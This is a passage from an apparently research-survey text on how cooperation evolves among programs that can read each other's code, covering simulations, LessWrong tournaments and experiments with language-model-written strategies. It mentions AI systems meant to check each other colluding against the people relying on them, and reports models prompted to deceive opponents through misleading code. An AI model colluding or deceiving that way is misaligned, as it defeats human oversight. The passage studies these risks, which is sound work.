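- **Syntactic signals** count the edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

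They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits. For 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution, they calculated all the equilibria and ran replicator dynamics from random starting populations.

The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

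| Caution level | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 consisted of mutual defection, and every population ended up defecting. At 0.48, every population reached full cooperation. The same switch occurred at the other thresholds, except that populations cycled in a few narrow ranges below them. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium above the thresholds, but no population settled on it.

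The change is abrupt because a program switches its move as soon as the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with crosses its caution level. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, the decisive match is DupocBot against TitForTatBot. At a transparency of about 0.47, DupocBot's signal about TitForTatBot assigns 64.5% to TitForTatBot, 11% to DupocBot and 4.5% to CooperateBot. DupocBot would cooperate with all three, and their probabilities add up to exactly 80%.

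Just below this threshold, DupocBot defects against TitForTatBot, but TitForTatBot still cooperates because its own total for DupocBot is about 93%. DupocBot can therefore exploit a population of TitForTatBots and spread through it. DupocBots also defect against each other at this level, so cooperation collapses. Just above the threshold, DupocBot cooperates with TitForTatBot, and no program in the library can exploit a TitForTatBot population. Even OBot, which exploits TitForTatBot at full transparency, fails here because TitForTatBot isn't certain enough to cooperate with it.

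At caution levels of 0.5 to 0.7, the threshold for behavioural signals is instead the point at which DupocBot starts cooperating with copies of itself.

These thresholds depend on how the programs use their information. The actual opponent is always the most probable candidate, so a program that considered only the most probable candidate would identify its opponent at any transparency above zero. A version of DupocBot that did this would cooperate with its copies and could probably spread among defectors as FairBot does. Cooperation may therefore require much less transparency than the cautious programs in this experiment need.

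Whether there is a single threshold also depends on the two unsettled matches in the eight-program library. If DupocBot can find the missing proofs, full cooperation still prevails at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels fully cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency.

Duclaux and colleagues treat transparency as something a designer can control. They are interested in AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work, where mutual cooperation would mean colluding against the people who rely on those checks. A designer of such systems would want to keep transparency below the threshold.

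### Ranges in which populations cycle

With behavioural signals, some populations below the threshold never settled. This happened at a transparency of 0.03 when the caution level was 0.7, from 0.13 to 0.15 when it was 0.8, and from 0.34 to 0.37 when it was 0.9. In these populations, CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot kept replacing one another, and both players cooperated in about 20% of matches on average. Syntactic signals produced no such cycles.

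The pattern results from how the programs play each other at a caution level of 0.8 and a transparency of 0.14. TitForTatBot and CupodBot cooperate with each other, although neither cooperates with copies of itself. EBot exploits CupodBot, so it spreads when CupodBot is common. DupocBot then spreads by exploiting EBot. Once few EBots remain, DupocBots earn almost nothing, and TitForTatBot and CupodBot can increase together again.

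Each program in this cycle misjudges some of its opponents. With full information, EBot would cooperate with CupodBot and with its own copies.

### Seeing only a degree of similarity

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies programs whose only information about their opponent is a number measuring how different the two programs are. In the paper's simplest example, each program has a threshold and cooperates if the number it receives is no greater than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two programs' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

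If both programs have a threshold of 1, the measured difference never exceeds it, so they always cooperate and earn 2. A player who wants to defect more often must lower their program's threshold, but this also makes the programs less similar. If one player lowers the threshold to 0.9, that player's program cooperates 80% of the time and the opponent's 90%. The player gains 0.2 by cooperating less but loses 0.3 because the opponent also cooperates less, and so earns 1.9.

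Raising the threshold above 1 also lowers a player's payoff. CooperateBot, an unconditional cooperator, in effect has an infinite threshold, and it is so different from the residents that they always defect against it. With the payoffs used here, every mutant with a different threshold earns strictly less against residents than residents earn against each other. CooperateBot therefore can't enter by neutral drift, just as it can't enter a clique. But unlike programs that require an exact match, programs with slightly different thresholds still cooperate most of the time.

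This allows a finite population to become less cooperative in small steps. Suppose some programs have a threshold 0.01 lower than the rest. They earn less while rare, but more once they exceed a quarter of the population. Among 100 players with β = 1, a single mutant with the lower threshold has about a 1.1% chance of taking over, while a mutant with the higher threshold has about a 0.4% chance of reversing the change. If mutations alter thresholds only by such small amounts, the population tends to move towards defection.

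Larger mutations can restore cooperation. If the residents' threshold has fallen to 0.01, mutants with a threshold of 1 spread once they make up about 1.5% of the population.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that even a signal with only two values supports the same range of outcomes that Tennenholtz found for fully readable programs. Their proof uses a measure that equals 0 if the opponent is exactly the expected program and 1 otherwise, which is essentially the comparison a CliqueBot makes. They also showed that more natural measures favour equal outcomes. Under certain conditions, including that no program seems more similar than an exact copy, the best equilibrium of a symmetric game such as the prisoner's dilemma gives both players the same payoff.

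### Learning to cooperate with similar opponents

To find out whether learning could lead to these equilibria, Oesterheld and colleagues trained small neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating and defecting were two mathematical functions that the networks had to approximate, so a network could also do something in between. Mutual cooperation gave each player −1 and mutual defection −5. The researchers trained the two networks in turn, each to raise its own payoff against the other.

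Starting from random networks, all 26 runs ended close to mutual defection, with an average payoff of about −5.3. A network gains from responding to similarity only if its opponent already does so, so this behaviour is hard to discover through small adjustments.

In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both its own copies and randomly generated opponents. Each network learned to cooperate when the difference was small and defect when it was large. The two networks then adjusted to each other as before. They cooperated almost fully at first but quickly lost some of that cooperation, and 26 of the 28 pairs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.8.

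The researchers also tried a learning method that takes into account how the opponent will learn. It sometimes found cooperation without the initial training, but changing only the random starting point could make it fail. In these experiments, cooperation could persist through further learning but rarely arose without the initial training. CliqueBot can arise more easily among defectors because a single mutation can produce the whole program.

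Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that similarity scores also affect language models. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, they told nine models how similar their opponent was. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but not at all at higher scores.

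Two of the models responded even to scores that were random noise. Such a score can't reveal a defector, so cooperation based on it would be as easy to exploit as cooperation by residents that can't detect hidden changes.

### When others only sometimes see a player's motives

Economists have studied a similar question about preferences. In the indirect evolutionary approach, players act on their own preferences, which may differ from the payoffs that determine how many copies they leave. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) covers cases where players observe their opponent's preferences always, never or with some probability.

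They found that if preferences are observable, only an efficient outcome can be stable, which rules out mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. If nobody can observe preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, and every strict equilibrium, including mutual defection, is stable. Program games with full transparency and with none have similar results, although the models differ.

Between these extremes, a strict equilibrium can become unstable even if players very rarely see each other's preferences. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) showed that this result depends on each signal fully revealing the opponent's preferences. If each signal is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium remains stable, however often players receive signals.

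A calculation for the program game shows why rare but perfect information can do more than frequent hints. Consider a mutant among DefectBots that cooperates only after a signal that its opponent is a copy. Let s be the probability of this signal when the opponent is a copy, and d its probability when the opponent is a DefectBot. If s is greater than d, the mutant spreads once its share of the population exceeds

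d / [2(s − d)].

If players can read the opponent's code in only 1% of matches but never make a mistake, then s = 0.01 and d = 0. The threshold is zero, so the mutant spreads, although very slowly, as soon as it has copies to meet. If a signal arrives in every match but is right only 51% of the time, then s = 0.51 and d = 0.49. The threshold is above 100%, so the mutant can't spread.

Rare information can thus make defection unstable without producing much cooperation. Programs that cooperate only in the 1% of matches where they recognise a copy of themselves earn 0.02 on average. They could earn close to 2 by cooperating whenever they have no information, but hidden defectors would then spread unless the residents detected them at least a third of the time.

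## Two tournaments in which entrants could read each other's code

Duclaux and colleagues took some of their eight programs from a tournament that Alex Mennen ran on the forum LessWrong in 2013. In 2020, the LessWrong user lsusr ran another contest with readable code, in which each program's share of the population depended on its score. Entrants in both contests wrote programs to beat other people's, so the starting mixtures reflect their guesses about what others would submit.

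### The 2013 tournament

Each entrant wrote one program in Scheme, a language that makes it easy to treat programs as data. The program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose a move. It played every other entry once. The payoffs were T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and the entrant with the highest total won half a bitcoin. If a program crashed or ran out of time, it received the payoff for cooperating and its opponent received the payoff for facing a defector, so nobody could gain by failing to answer.

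Entrants could describe their strategies to each other but couldn't copy code. When a reader posted a template for a clique, Mennen replied that using it would break this rule.

According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the three highest scorers among the 21 entries all ignored their opponents' code and chose moves at random. Luck greatly affected the scores. For example, three entrants submitted identical CooperateBots, which scored 24, 26 and 28. A participant later reran the tournament 100 times, and two programs that nearly always defected scored highest.

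| Entrant | How the program decided | Official score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | defected at random half the time | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | defected at random half the time | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | simulated its opponent, but defected in every official match | 34 | 36.15 |
| BloodyShrimp | simulated its opponent and tried to exploit other simulators | 34 | 34.37 |
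| Quinn | cooperated only with the CooperateBots | 33 | 37.08 |
| Three entrants | CooperateBot | 24–28 | 26.1 |

selbram meant to copy the opponent's simulated move, but only if the opponent passed a check designed to exclude CooperateBots, random programs and others that didn't simulate meaningfully. selbram expected many similar entries and a lot of mutual cooperation. In the official run, the program ended up behaving like DefectBot.

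BloodyShrimp's program looked for signs that its opponent was simulating an altered copy of it, but it gained mostly from simpler programs, such as those that tested whether an opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot. The sample entry that Mennen provided was a program of this kind and uses the same rule as TitForTatBot.

### Why defection paid

Always defecting instead of always cooperating gains 1 point against every opponent but loses 2 against each one that stops cooperating in response. Always cooperating therefore scores higher only if more than half the opponents respond this way. The averages imply that about 13 of a CooperateBot's 20 opponents cooperated with it, while about 8 of 20 cooperated with selbram's program. Only about five opponents stopped cooperating in response to defection, so defecting scored about 10 points more.

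The random programs fall in between. Average scores drop from about 36 for a program that never cooperates to 35 for one that cooperates 20% of the time, 32 at 50% and 26 at 100%. Random play could fool opponents that simulated it, because a program might cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real match. But in the reruns it still did no better on average than always defecting.

Nobody entered a plain DefectBot. One participant checked the programs that had cooperated with selbram's program and found that all but two would always have cooperated with DefectBot too. One of the two exceptions was Margaret Sy's random program.

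Quinn's program scored slightly higher than selbram's. It lost 3 points by cooperating with the three CooperateBots, but gained about 4 because about two more of the other entries cooperated with it than with selbram's program. Some of the entries that cooperated probably tested how it treated CooperateBot, so it could pass their test and then defect against them. It also waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that simulated it more than once could run out of time and lose the 1 point that mutual defection would have given that opponent.

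An entrant called nshepperd considered a version of PrudentBot's rule, which would have exploited the CooperateBots, but removed the test against DefectBot because exploiting CooperateBots would make some other conditional cooperators defect. The finished program had a bug that made it crash when it simulated certain opponents, and it scored 25.

The people who submitted CooperateBot had guessed wrongly about the other entries. One had simulated many of the strategies discussed on the forum, and CooperateBot did fairly well in those simulations because many of the strategies checked whether an opponent would cooperate with it. Another expected the other programs to cooperate with CooperateBot but perhaps not with each other. A reader pointed out that people designing programs to exploit others were unlikely to discuss them in public. One entrant announced a program that cooperated only with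 opponents that would cooperate with CooperateBot, but submitted one that defected only against those opponents.

The tournament therefore suggests that being able to read code makes cooperation profitable only if enough opponents base their own decision to cooperate on the code they read.

### What the scores say about evolution

Several participants asked for a version with many generations, but nobody in the results thread reported running one. The averages from the 100 reruns give a rough idea of how the first generation would change the population. The average entry scored about 29.5, so if entries were copied in proportion to their scores, Quinn's share would rise by 26% and selbram's by 23%, while each CooperateBot's would fall by 11%.

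In later generations, defectors would earn less as the exploitable programs disappeared, and conditional cooperators could spread among them if any had survived that long. The scores are not enough to identify which entries could do this, because no program played against itself.

### The Darwin Game

In *The Darwin Game* (2020), lsusr set the rules for a contest that ran over many generations. On each turn, two programs each asked for a whole number of points from 0 to 5. If the requests added up to 5 or less, both got what they asked for. Otherwise, neither got anything. A match lasted 100 turns, and the programs could read each other's source code and knew the current round number.

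Every entry began with 100 copies, which met other copies at random. An entry's share of all the points scored in one round became its share of the population in the next. This is the replicator rule with no baseline fitness. There was no mutation, so a program that died out never returned. The population started with 54 programs, including about 20 deliberately simple ones that lsusr added, such as one that always asked for 0.

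This game isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because the best reply to a program that always asks for 3 is to give in and ask for 2. A program that insists on 3 therefore does well against opponents that give in and gets nothing against opponents that also insist. Cooperation usually means taking turns to ask for 3 and 2, which gives each program 2.5 on average.

When a program met a copy of itself, both automatically received 2.5 points per turn. Two different programs could do almost as well, but they often wasted a few turns settling which would ask for 3 first. Each program therefore had a weak form of CliqueBot's advantage, and a common program did slightly better than a rare one even if both were fully cooperative.

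### The clique's membership check

The contest was a variation on one that Zvi Mowshowitz had entered as a student and described on LessWrong in 2017. In the earlier game, programs couldn't read each other's code. A classmate organised a clique whose members recognised each other by opening with 2, 0 and 2. They shared the points with each other and asked for 3 against everyone else. The clique beat the outsiders, but members who had secretly broken the agreement then did better than both the outsiders and the loyal members. Like the secret handshake, the opening moves couldn't show what a program would do later.

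In 2020, a player called Vanilla_cabs tried to solve this problem by having clique members compare code. Each member submitted a CloneBot with a shared section and a private section meant to run only from round 90. Before cooperating, a CloneBot checked that its opponent's shared section matched its own and that every line of the private section was indented far enough to stay inside the space reserved for it. Two CloneBots then used differences between their private sections to determine which would ask for 3 first, so they wasted no turns.

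Vanilla_cabs showed the code only to members and left an obvious weakness in it to see who would report it. Only one member did. Of the ten players who promised to join, eight submitted CloneBots, one submitted nothing, and one, Multicore, submitted EarlyBirdMimicBot, or MimicBot for short.

MimicBot contained a character that the membership check treated as the end of a line but the programming language did not. As a result, part of the shared section became a comment, and Multicore's own code ran in its place. Multicore took more than eight hours to find this method, and at least one other member had looked for a way around the check but failed to find one.

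A CliqueBot would have rejected MimicBot, but the CloneBots had to accept different private sections, which gave them the same weakness as Howard's subroutine test.

### Why MimicBot did better than the clique

MimicBot didn't exploit the CloneBots. It was programmed to cooperate with them until round 90, as they did with each other, but it also kept cooperating with outsiders. The CloneBots often gave in to outsiders at first, but played 3 against them more and more often between rounds 10 and 60.

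To model the effect of this aggression simply, suppose CloneBots always ask outsiders for 3. Half the outsiders give in and ask for 2, while the other half also insist on 3. Programs in all other pairings average 2.5 each. If MimicBot is rare, the average payoffs per turn are as follows.

| | CloneBots are 20% of the population | CloneBots are 60% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| CloneBot | 1.7 | 2.1 |
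| Outsider that insists | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Outsider that gives in | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| MimicBot | 2.5 | 2.5 |

MimicBot earns the most in both cases because it doesn't take part in the fighting. CloneBots would earn more than MimicBot only if over five-sixths of the outsiders gave in. CloneBots earn more than the outsiders that insist only if they make up more than two-sevenths (about 29%) of the population. They started with 8 of the 54 entries, about 15%.

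Comments on the results support this account. In the discussion of rounds 10 to 20 of *The Darwin Game*, one player observed that the clique lacked critical mass and expected its hostility to hurt its own members the most. Under a later post, another player explained that MimicBot gained because the CloneBots and the outsiders wore each other down. The program that always asked for 2 also lasted longer than expected, as the model would predict for outsiders that give in.

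### Reading code by running it

Some programs tried to exploit simple opponents by simulating them. AbstractSpyTreeBot, by Zack M. Davis, exploited most of lsusr's simple programs almost perfectly. For example, a program that predicts its opponent will always ask for 1 can ask for 4 and collect 400 points in a match, compared with 250 from equal sharing.

MeasureBot, by a player called Measure, did this without simulation. After an opponent had repeated a low request three times, MeasureBot assumed that it would do so again and asked for the rest.

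Running an opponent's code also let the opponent attack the program running it. According to an early results post in *The Darwin Game* (2020), when AbstractSpyTreeBot simulated MeasureBot, MeasureBot altered AbstractSpyTreeBot to ask for 0 for the rest of the match. MeasureBot then asked for 5 on every turn and won 500–0. AbstractSpyTreeBot was one of 54 entries, so at the start this raised MeasureBot's average score by only about 2% compared with sharing equally.

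Multicore worried about such attacks and let MimicBot simulate only very short, simple programs. MimicBot tried every sequence of 2s and 3s for the next few turns and chose the one with the best result. Multicore had also persuaded two people to submit PasswordBots, which always asked for 3 unless their opponent began by asking for 2 twice, in which case they asked for 2 for the rest of the match. MimicBot could discover this by simulation and earn 298 points from them.

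MimicBot simulated only these two programs. At the start, they raised its average score by less than 1% compared with equal sharing, and both had died out by round 7. Multicore concluded afterwards that MimicBot hadn't needed simulation. It behaved much like a selective exploiter, taking extra points from a few weak programs while cooperating with most of the others.

### The official result

The concluding post of *The Darwin Game* reports that MeasureBot led for the first 20 rounds and MimicBot overtook it during the next 20. Eighteen of the simplest programs had died out by round 18. AbstractSpyTreeBot, which had profited from them, died out in round 26. All eight CloneBots died out between rounds 43 and 49, so none reached round 90, when their private code would have run. Some members of the clique had also secretly formed a smaller clique for use after round 90.

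The remaining programs cooperated well with each other, and the rest of the contest was slow. MeasureBot died out in round 436 and BendBot, Mowshowitz's entry, in round 579. The last rival, a short program by Insub, survived until round 1,208. Its first request was 2, and once the two programs' requests added up to 5, it copied its opponent's previous request, so the two took turns making the larger request.

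The automatic payoff between copies helps explain why MimicBot won and why it took so long. Suppose two programs average 2.45 points per turn against each other and 2.5 against their own copies. A program with 60% of the population then earns slightly more than its rival, but needs about 320 rounds to reach 99%. Mowshowitz argued that once everyone cooperates, the program with the largest share at that point goes on to win.

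### Two other runs with the same programs

lsusr's first attempt had two bugs, which *The Mutant Game* explains. The programs received their own previous move in place of their opponent's, and the round number they received was always 0. The name refers to these faults, not to mutation among the programs. A second attempt left out AbstractSpyTreeBot by mistake. The table compares these runs with the official one.

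| Run | What happened to the CloneBots | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Official | died out in rounds 43–49 | MimicBot, the only survivor |
| Without AbstractSpyTreeBot | died out in rounds 42–60 | MimicBot, with three other programs still present at round 500 |
| With two bugs | outlived all the outsiders | a CloneBot by Taleuntum |

In the run with bugs, the CloneBots grew from about 15% of the population to more than half by round 10. According to *The Mutant Game*, every outsider except MimicBot had been eliminated by round 50. MimicBot, which was still passing as a member, lasted until round 243.

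The bugs also made the clique's members score unequally against each other, with matches ending 300–200 instead of 250–250. Which program got 300 depended partly on the round number, and because that number never changed, the same programs kept winning. Taleuntum's CloneBot gained ground on the other members this way while they all still used the same shared code.

### What these contests leave open

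MimicBot's two victories suggest that its success didn't depend on AbstractSpyTreeBot being present. But Multicore had seen the CloneBots' code before submitting MimicBot and designed it to pass their test, so these runs give little evidence of how well it would have done without a clique to join. Multicore later listed a contest without MimicBot among the reruns worth trying.

Small changes to the starting population could also have mattered. A reader of Mowshowitz's earlier account simulated a clique among outsiders that either gave in or fought back. The clique eliminated everyone else when it started with 28% of the population, with 31% giving in and 41% fighting back. It died out when 30% gave in and 42% fought back.

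The official run had no mutation, so it can't show whether a population of MimicBots would resist new programs. Nobody in the contest had the chance to write a program to exploit MimicBot, because Multicore kept the bot's code secret until entries had closed. Davis, however, had published AbstractSpyTreeBot's code at least a week before the deadline, which gave Measure time to design an attack on it.

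## Programs written by language models or shaped by learning

People wrote the programs in those tournaments, but language models can now write such programs too, and can revise them after each match. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave one model three different instructions and used replicator dynamics to find out which would win. Other researchers have applied selection to model-written strategies that can't read each other's code, or have studied learning instead of selection.

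### One model with three aims

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked language models to read the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a program that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

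In the main experiment, two copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each copy described a strategy in words and then turned it into a Python program. During the match, the program received the opponent's source code as well as the moves so far. Afterwards, each copy saw the other's program and the results, and wrote a new program for the next match. A run consisted of ten matches, and the researchers carried out ten runs. They gave the model one of three aims:

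- **Cooperative:** maximise its score in the most cooperative way available, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but defend itself against exploitation.
- **Deceptive:** maximise its score and consider misleading the opponent, including through the way its code looks.
- **Payoff-maximising:** maximise its score, with no instruction about cooperation or deception.

The aims affected what the model wrote. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. By its classification, the cooperative type mostly defended itself against the opponent's previous program, while the deceptive type tried to exploit that program most often and was the only type to use feints much. But the deceptive type didn't score much more than its opponents, and all three types generally did best when paired with the cooperative type.

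It can be hard to hide something in code that the opponent receives in full. One deceptive program was written for a second game, the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. The model's plan was for a program that would predict the opponent's next move and disguise this with misleading comments and a decoy function that looked like a simpler rule. The finished program had no decoy function and no comments, which the instructions for writing code had forbidden, and its prediction step is easy to find.

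### Why the programs stopped reading code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced how each program used its opponent's source code. Programs used it most in the first match, when the model had no earlier results to learn from. After that, they relied mainly on the moves made during the match. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat. The model still responded to the opponent's code when it wrote new programs. From the second match on, only about 10% of them showed no link to the opponent's previous program.

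Programs that stop reading their opponents' code lose some of the protection that reading it gives. In a ten-round match with these payoffs, tit for tat scores 9 against an unconditional defector, while two defectors score 10 each. Tit for tat therefore spreads among defectors only once it exceeds 1/17 of the population, whereas FairBot has no such threshold.

Tit for tat can also be invaded by a mutant that plays the same way until the last round and then defects. The mutant scores 32 against tit for tat, while tit for tat scores 30 against its own copies. The number of rounds in each match was available to the model, so it could have written such a program. Only a program that reads its opponent's code could detect the mutant before it defects.

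In a separate test, another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote ten pairs of programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar code. The two programs in each pair were written independently. They cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and almost always kept cooperating once both had done so.

 The comparison of code may not deserve the credit, though, because the prompt also suggested tit for tat as a fallback.

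### Which aim wins under selection

For the evolutionary analysis, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured the average payoff of each type against each other type and applied replicator dynamics to the resulting table. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations made up entirely of the cooperative type or entirely of the deceptive type were both stable, and the starting mixture determined which one a population reached. In the Coin Game, the payoff-maximising type took over whatever the starting mixture. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because strategies like tit for tat are easy to write, while the Coin Game needs programs that can reason about space and time.

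This analysis measures competition among three prompts with fixed average payoffs. It doesn't include code mutation or chance, so neutral drift and indirect invasion can't occur. The cooperative prompt might produce many exploitable programs, but this would affect the result only if one of the other two prompts already produced programs that exploited them.

The stability of the deceptive type means only that the other two types earn less against it than it earns against itself. That could be true whether its programs mostly cooperate or mostly defect with each other, so its stability also doesn't show how often they defect.

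### Selection among strategies that can't read code

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, also had models write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but these strategies took only past moves as input. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. The researchers repeated this with three styles of prompt. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, and in some, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed by mistake.

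The population had 12 players, each with one attitude. For every match, a player drew one of its attitude's 25 strategies at random. At each step, a copy of one player, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, replaced a random player. The process had no mutation and ran until only one attitude remained.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the aggressive attitude took over, as a range across models and prompt styles. The last row gives the percentage expected if all three attitudes were equally successful.

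| | 4 of 12 aggressive, no mistakes | 4 of 12 aggressive, with mistakes | 8 of 12 aggressive, no mistakes | 8 of 12 aggressive, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues | 4–19 | 15–37 | 35–66 | 41–63 |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | 2–27 | 14–40 | 12–65 | 52–77 |
| Equal success | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Aggression did worse than chance in every case without mistakes, but adding mistakes usually improved its results. Willis and colleagues suggest that mistakes conceal aggression, because without them a defection after a long run of cooperation is a clear sign of exploitation. Differences between models are harder to interpret in Zúñiga Bolívar's study because each company's model also turned its own strategies into code.

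The highest figure in the third column for Willis and colleagues, 66%, came from ChatGPT-4o with the plainest prompt. Its aggressive strategies earned 1.81 per round against each other, while cooperative and neutral ones earned 1.55 against them, so a lone cooperator would do badly. But the cooperative and neutral players earned about 3 from each other. In the starting population of eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players, players of all three attitudes averaged about 1.94, so aggression took over about as often as chance would predict.

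The cooperative and neutral attitudes were nearly neutral mutants of each other in the evolutionary sense. With ChatGPT-4o and the plainest prompt, they earned 2.99 or 3.00 in every pairing between them. Once the aggressive players were gone, which of the two took over was mostly a matter of chance. Aggressive players never returned, so the experiment couldn't show what would happen if one of the two attitudes was easier to exploit. It therefore covers only the first of the two steps in an indirect invasion.

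*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) used a similar method with three models and three social dilemmas, letting simulated users imitate whichever combination of model and attitude earned more. Larger groups tended to end up mostly selfish, with low payoffs. One reason may be that it is harder to withhold cooperation from a single defector when hundreds of players share the same outcome.

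### Strategies written in prose

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), the strategies are short documents in ordinary English, and a language model reads both players' documents to decide each move.

One player decides whether to share a sum equally or keep it all, and then the roles reverse. Over both roles, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma with T = 7.55, R = 6.87, P = 4.11 and S = 3.43.

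Glass compared nine strategies, several of which resemble programs discussed earlier. Generous always shares and Selfish never does. Mirror, like FairBot, shares if the other player would share with it. Like PrudentBot, Cooperation Coalition refuses to share with unconditional cooperators. Chivalry follows TitForTatBot's rule and treats each player as that player would treat an unconditional cooperator.

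When two Mirrors meet, mutual sharing and mutual refusal are both consistent with their rule. Löb's theorem proves that two FairBots cooperate, but the outcome between Mirrors depends on the model that reads the documents, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose sharing. Two other models each agreed with at least 78 of its 81 decisions, and the disagreements were mostly about whether to punish a player for how it treats others.

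Glass then calculated how the strategies' shares of the population would change under strong selection, starting from 2,000 random mixtures. About 80% of the mixtures led to a population divided equally among Mirror, Cooperation Coalition and a third conditional cooperator, with almost no Generous. The other 20% led to a population with 19% Chivalry and 17% Generous. In both populations, nearly all the programs cooperated.

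The second outcome is possible because Chivalry punishes anyone who exploits Generous. In a population of only Generous and Chivalry, a strategy like Cooperation Coalition gains 0.68 from each Generous it exploits and loses 2.76 to each Chivalry, so it spreads only if there are more than four Generous for every Chivalry. With the payoffs used for TitForTatBot and PrudentBot, the threshold was two to one. Selfish can't spread in the second population either, because Generous would have to make up more than 80% of it.

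Glass argues that punishing unconditional cooperators stops them from entering through neutral drift. This holds while the punishers are present, but the punishers can also drift away, as PrudentBots do. This problem does not appear under Glass's selection rule, which gives equal shares to strategies with equal payoffs. The rule therefore produces no neutral drift, and the nine documents never change.

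### Learners that can predict each other

Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, studied two learners that adjust their decision rules after each single-round prisoner's dilemma. The rules resemble the simulating FairBot. With some probability, a learner predicts the opponent's move against it and responds to the prediction; otherwise it acts without predicting. Each learner adjusts four probabilities: the probability that it predicts, and the probabilities that it cooperates after predicting cooperation, after predicting defection, and without predicting.

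Ordinary learners change these probabilities in whatever direction would raise their own payoff if the opponent stayed the same. They ended up always defecting. Hutter also tested opponent-aware learners, which account for how the opponent will adjust in response. These reliably learned to cooperate, with average payoffs of about 29 out of the 30 available from mutual cooperation. Only the ordinary learners failed to reach cooperation, though Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite the paper as showing that transparent learners in general don't reach it.

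Hutter then started both kinds of learner close to the simulating FairBot to see whether cooperation would last. They initially predicted the opponent 95% of the time, and cooperated 95% of the time after predicted cooperation or without a prediction, but only 5% of the time after predicted defection. The ordinary learners cooperated at first, but began to predict less often and to reward cooperation less, and cooperation declined after a few hundred steps. The opponent-aware learners kept predicting and were still cooperating after 1,000 steps.

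The ordinary learners moved towards unconditional cooperation because it gave them higher payoffs. Hutter's payoffs are T = 40, R = 30, P = 10 and S = 0. Two players with the starting probabilities cooperate about 66% of the time, because each predicted defection tends to cause another. They average about 23 each. An unconditional cooperator's opponent cooperates 95% of the time, so the unconditional cooperator averages 28.5.

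In an evolving population whose residents used these starting probabilities, this advantage would raise CooperateBot's share to about 92% through selection alone. DefectBot could begin to spread once that share passed about 58%. Errors can therefore make CooperateBot spread by selection instead of neutral drift, as a payoff penalty for reading code does. Smaller errors would give CooperateBot a smaller advantage.

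Opponent-aware learners avoid becoming too generous because they take into account that their opponents would respond by defecting. Replicator dynamics does not account for such later effects, so a program can spread even if its spread later allows defectors to invade.

### When a language model supplies the mutations

Several researchers have used language models to rewrite code and then selected among the results, but mostly in competitive games. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) evolves strategies for capture the flag, and *Digital Red Queen* (2026) evolves programs for Core War, in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) starts each new round of rewriting from the three highest-rated programs.

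In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a model repeatedly rewrites a program that plays social dilemmas, based on the program's results. But all players run the same program, so a mutant never competes with residents. An unconditional cooperator could score as well as a conditional one because there are no defectors to exploit it.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a model reads one player's program and writes the best reply it can for the other player. The programs quickly found the best joint outcome in three simple coordination games, where both players always receive the same payoff, so neither can gain by exploiting the other. Their results were unstable in a more complex food-gathering game.

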